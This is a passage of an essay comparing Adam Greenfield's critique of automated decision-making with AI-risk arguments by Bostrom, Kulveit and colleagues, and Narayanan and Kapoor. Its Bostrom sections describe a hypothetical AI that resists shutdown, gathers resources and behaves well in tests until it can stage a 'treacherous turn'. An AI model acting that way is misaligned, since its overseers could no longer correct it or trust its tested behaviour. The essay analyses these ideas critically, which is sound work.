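Keeping a judge in charge does not fully solve this, because the recommendation may change how the judge thinks about blame. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases with and without a recommendation to the judge. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency made lenient decisions 30–40% more common. In one version of the paper, Albright suggests that recommendations may reduce judges' liability for mistakes. If a judge follows a recommendation to release someone who then commits a crime, the judge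 can point to the recommendation. The judge still signs the order, but has less reason to fear having to defend it.

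## Greenfield's argument beside mainstream views of AI risk

In the cases described so far, a bank, a government department or a court chose to let software decide. The best-known argument about AI risk concerns software that takes control without being given it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made that argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), three years before *Radical Technologies* came out. The published extracts from Greenfield's chapter do not mention Bostrom or superintelligence, though other parts of the chapter may.

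### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom's argument starts with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at working out how to achieve something. A system could be better than any human at planning, chemistry and persuasion and use all three to make paperclips. It might understand exactly why people find this goal stupid, but that would give it no reason to stop unless it already cared what people thought.

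Bostrom then argues that very different goals lead to the same intermediate aims. A system built to make paperclips will make fewer if someone switches it off or rewrites its goal, and more if it gets extra metal, energy and computing power. A system built to cure malaria has the same reasons to stay switched on and acquire more computers. He therefore expects a sufficiently capable system to protect itself, keep its goal intact and collect resources, even if nobody asked it to and it has no survival instinct.

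Giving a system a limited goal may not help. Suppose engineers tell a system to make a million paperclips, and it scores 1 if they exist and 0 if they do not. Once it has made them, it may assign a 99.9999% probability to having counted correctly, so its expected score is 0.999999. Building better sensors and counting again might raise that to 0.9999999. The gain is tiny, but the system keeps building sensors because its score doesn't fall when it uses more resources. The engineers could add a penalty for using resources, but then they would have to get the penalty right too.

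Bostrom argues that a system clever enough to expect people to switch it off for behaving like this has a reason to behave well until it is strong enough to resist. He calls the eventual change in behaviour a treacherous turn. Good behaviour in tests would then be weak evidence that a system is safe. If one such system got far enough ahead of everyone else, its goal would shape the future, and a small mistake in that goal could lead to human extinction.

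Bostrom's argument shows that a highly intelligent machine devoted to making paperclips is possible, but not that anyone is likely to build one. A reason to gather resources can also be outweighed by other reasons, which is why most people who want money do not rob banks. Bostrom would say that nobody yet knows how to give a machine those other reasons reliably, and that with a superintelligence one failure might be catastrophic. He wrote before any system could plan at anything like this level, so he had to reason from what such a system would have reason to do.

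Much of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is about technical safeguards, such as confining a system or teaching it goals that are safe to pursue. According to Goertzel (2015), in a critical essay that borrows the book's title, Bostrom also argues for heavy regulation, and perhaps for restricting advanced work to a few government-approved researchers.

### Taking control and giving it away

Bostrom and Greenfield are both wary of the word "singularity". Greenfield does not believe in one, and Bostrom says in his opening chapter, *Past developments and present capabilities*, that his book is not about the "miscellaneous notions" that go by that name. Bostrom's objection is partly to the word itself, since he takes seriously the idea that a machine could rapidly improve itself.

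They disagree much more about who does the harm. In Bostrom's account a machine does it, after its developers have made a mistake. Greenfield looks for the people who own the machine and profit from it. His host at Virtual Futures, Luke Robert Mason, asked whether people should simply accept that they exist to train the machines that will replace them. Greenfield talked about who could welcome that idea rather than whether machines could take over. He said that only people with a roof, food and healthcare for life could embrace it, and he called doing so "an abdication of responsibility".

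Bostrom describes a machine that has to outwit its operators, who would stop it if they could. In Greenfield's account, the operators choose to buy the technology, and their customers accept it. He included himself among those customers, telling Lawrence that he could not imagine life in 2017 without his smartphone. He suspected that people avoid thinking hard about such devices because they know they are complicit.

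Greenfield and Bostrom also differ in their standards of evidence. Greenfield's rule is to judge a technology by its use, and Bostrom's book contains hardly any evidence by that standard. The rule works well for loan software, because a city or a regulator can study the first thousand refusals and change the system, but it works badly for a disaster that can happen only once.

Greenfield came close to this problem at Virtual Futures when he praised the theory of normal accidents. The sociologist Charles Perrow set out the theory in a 1984 book, though Greenfield dated it to the 1960s. Perrow argued that in a complicated plant with tightly connected parts, such as a nuclear reactor, small faults will sometimes combine in ways nobody foresaw, whatever safeguards the engineers add. Greenfield concluded that institutions should expect mistakes and stop demanding perfection. Bostrom could accept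 all of this and become more worried, because if accidents are bound to happen and one of them might do permanent harm, waiting to learn from them is a poor plan.

### A machine that does what its owner wants

Even if researchers solved Bostrom's problem, the result could confirm Greenfield's worry. A bank might buy a perfectly aligned system, one that pursues exactly the goals the bank intends, never lies to it and never resists being switched off. The bank wants to lend only where it expects a profit, and it does not want to pay anyone to listen to complaints. The system refuses an applicant and, on the bank's instructions, gives her no reason. Nothing has gone wrong from the bank's point of view, but the applicant is no better off than if the system had been badly aligned.

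Bostrom discusses at length a more ambitious idea, which is to have a superintelligence work out what humanity as a whole would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. Greenfield's case against "smart cities" applies to this idea. In a passage that Fox quotes from the book, Greenfield says their promoters believe in "one and only one universal and transcendently correct solution" to each human need. He told Lawrence that a city has no such solutions because its residents have different values, and that municipal politics is a rough way of accommodating as many of them as possible.

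On a given street, bus passengers may want a bus lane while shopkeepers want parking. A machine might predict the effect of each on journey times and sales far better than the council could. But somebody still has to decide whose loss matters more, and if councillors decide, the losing side can vote against them. This is a good reason to keep machines from settling political disputes, but a much weaker objection to a machine that diagnoses pneumonia, because the patient and the doctor want the same thing.

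### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, makes the argument closest to Greenfield's within AI-risk research. It describes how people could lose control of their future even if no machine ever seized power.

They start from the observation that economies, governments and cultures serve people tolerably well. One reason is that people deliberately steer these systems, by voting and by choosing what to buy. A less obvious reason is that the systems have always needed people to run them. A company needs workers, a government needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and all of these people can strike, quit or refuse an order. A ruler who ignores them for long runs into trouble.

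AI weakens this second source of influence as it becomes a cheaper substitute for human work. A manager may prefer to keep her staff, but if her competitors replace theirs and cut prices, she has to follow or close. As wages shrink, ordinary customers have less power to determine what companies make. Governments also come to depend less on people. Suppose a state raises £80 of every £100 of its revenue from taxes on people's work and spending. A general strike would soon bankrupt it. If AI companies later supply £90 of every £100, the same strike threatens only the remaining £10, and the government has more reason to listen to the companies.

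Kulveit and colleagues then argue that these losses reinforce one another. Companies that grow rich from AI can lobby for laws that favour them, and media made by AI can change what voters want. People who lose influence over the economy would normally use politics to regain it, but they would be losing political influence too. Eventually they might be unable to secure the food and energy they need, even if each AI system had always done what its owner asked.

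Greenfield anticipated parts of this. In his opening passage, too, nobody plans the result. In the 2017 videos for his publisher, he said that "More and more of us are actually unnecessary to the operations of the economy". He also pointed out to Lawrence that Americans who get health insurance through their job are in no position to object when an employer brings in new technology. Kulveit and colleagues add an explanation of why people who lose their economic use may also lose political power, which connects these remarks.

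They also go much further than Greenfield, whose concern is the person who cannot get an answer from a bank, and warn that humanity may never recover its influence. Capitalism is less central to their argument, because rival governments have the same reason as rival companies to replace people with something cheaper. A change of owners would therefore not be enough to stop the process.

Pensioners are a difficult case for this theory because few of them work, yet politicians court them for their votes. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among workers whose cooperation the state still needs, and that nobody knows how long voting rights would remain effective if the state stopped needing it. A second objection is that people with capable and loyal AI advisers would see the danger coming. They might, but the manager in the example also sees it coming and replaces her staff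 anyway, because no agreement binds her competitors. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose measuring how much influence people are losing, taxing the revenue from AI and requiring human oversight of important decisions, though they do not claim to have a complete solution.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything over decades. They reject the view of AI as a coming superintelligence.

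Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argue that putting a technology to use is a separate process from inventing it, and a slow one. Early factories ran all their machines from one steam engine through shafts and belts. Replacing the engine with an electric motor saved little. The large gains came much later, when owners gave each machine its own motor, rearranged the building around the flow of work and retrained the workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They cite a tool for predicting sepsis from the health-records company Epic, which looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

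Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Bostrom about whether intelligence leads to power. They argue that a system's power depends on what people allow it to do, and that people can limit its permissions, monitor it and install automatic cut-offs. They also argue that a machine foolish enough to cause a catastrophe when asked to make paperclips would have failed at smaller jobs first, so nobody would give it a large one. Bostrom's idea of a "treacherous turn" is meant to counter this reasoning, because a deceptive machine would pass the small tests on purpose. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem that developers can look for before and after release. Whether they are right depends on whether the tests are good enough to detect a particular machine's deception, which no general argument can settle.

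AI's abilities have grown quickly since they wrote, as the results on freelance projects show. This growth does not refute a theory about adoption, but it leaves institutions less time to adjust than a comparison with electricity suggests.

Robodebt is a harder case for Narayanan and Kapoor. Officials launched it despite the warning signs in their own pilot. Caution about high stakes protects people only if those who decide to use a system also suffer when it fails, and the welfare recipients who got the false bills had no say in the decision. Narayanan and Kapoor do worry about inequality and concentrated power, so they would recognize the harm, but the case casts doubt on their expectation that institutions will move carefully.

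### Greenfield's remedies

In a favourable review, *Game-changers could be great*, Martinez observes that Greenfield concentrates on the problem and "only touches on potential solutions". Greenfield discussed solutions more in interviews.

Greenfield told Lawrence that when someone promises to use a technology for good, the reply should be "Benefit for whom, and at what cost?" He applied this at Virtual Futures after Matthew Chalmers, an academic, described a meeting he had just come from at the Treasury. Officials there wanted to know what they might do with distributed ledgers, the family of shared databases that includes blockchain. Greenfield advised them to ask what they hoped to achieve and whether they could achieve it without a new and unproven technology. The advice is ordinary but good, since a city that wants faster decisions on parking fines, for example, might only need another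 clerk.

He also wants the political left to learn how technology works. Fox quotes his warning that people on the left "absolutely cannot allow their eyes to glaze over" when the subject comes up. He meant that they should know how programs exchange data, how the shape of a network affects what passes through it, and how companies govern themselves. He thought it fatuous to tell everyone to learn to code. If the left didn't learn how technology works, he told Lawrence, nearly all the experts would be authoritarians or techno-libertarians.

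Greenfield's advice to learn how companies work is in tension with his claim that the reasons for a neural network's decisions cannot be recovered. If the bank's own engineers cannot say why the network refused an applicant, a well-read activist will not find out either. But the activist could discover what goal the bank set for the network, how many refusals the bank later reversed and who approved the purchase. Following Greenfield's advice is therefore a way of pursuing the algorithmic accountability he dismissed.

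His third remedy is local organizing. At Virtual Futures he recommended neighbourhood councils, committees and "the work of retail politics", by which he meant talking to people face to face. He named the Kurdish-led movement in northern Syria as a model, and told a listener who wanted to end capitalism to read *Democratic Confederalism* by Abdullah Öcalan, the founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party. He thought cities could own some technical systems, and asked why people who imagine driverless vehicles always picture private cars rather than public transport.

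A city that owned driverless buses could let residents vote on the routes, but it could not build a general AI, which takes far more money and computing power than any neighbourhood has. It could refuse to buy one, although Kulveit and colleagues would expect this to put it at a disadvantage if other cities did not refuse. Robodebt, a government scheme, showed that public ownership does not guarantee accountability. Greenfield told Lawrence that he could not say what a cooperative on the scale of a whole network would look like. He put the chance of achieving the society he hoped for, one of overlapping collectives, above zero but said it was "not a very large one".

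### The four futures

Radical Technologies ends with four futures, which Greenfield offers as possibilities, not predictions. Ludlam describes the first, "Green Plenty", as a world in which automation has freed people from work and brought society close to "Fully Automated Luxury Communism", a left-wing slogan for shared abundance produced by machines. The other three extend present trends, and Ludlam found them plausible and chilling.

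Fox compares the extremes with those in *Manna*, a novella by Marshall Brain. In the story, software gives fast-food workers orders through headsets, and Americans who lose their jobs to machines end up in government dormitories. In Australia, citizens own the machines together and live as they please. The two countries have much the same technology but differ in who owns it.

Greenfield was uneasy even about the pleasant future. He told Lawrence that the slogan's supporters had not considered what unlimited abundance does to people. He compared it to obesity, because human bodies evolved when food was scarce and cope badly now that it is cheap. At Virtual Futures, he said a basic income would fail without public healthcare and a right to housing, because privatized services would take the money back in fees.

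Gradual disempowerment is a more serious difficulty for Green Plenty. Its citizens do not work, so they cannot strike, and the machines run without them. They would have to secure their share through laws and ownership while their labour still gave them bargaining power.

### Audits and liability

Current proposals in the United States mostly concern the few companies that build the largest models. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start before the standards are set. Greenfield's question about who pays applies here too, because an auditor has a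 reason to please the company that hires it.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares three larger proposals before Congress, none of them yet law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

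These powers suit Bostrom's problem much better than Greenfield's. A regulator that tests a model before release may find that it deceives its testers, but the tests will not reveal that a bank plans to use the model to refuse loans without giving reasons.

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. If an AI agent broke into a company's computers against its developer's wishes, the company could sue the developer. The loan applicant is also a third party, but the bank bought the software to produce refusals like hers, so a rule about unintended actions would probably not help her. The European rules on credit scoring would help her more, because they give her rights against the companies that score and refuse her, even when the software works as its developer intended.
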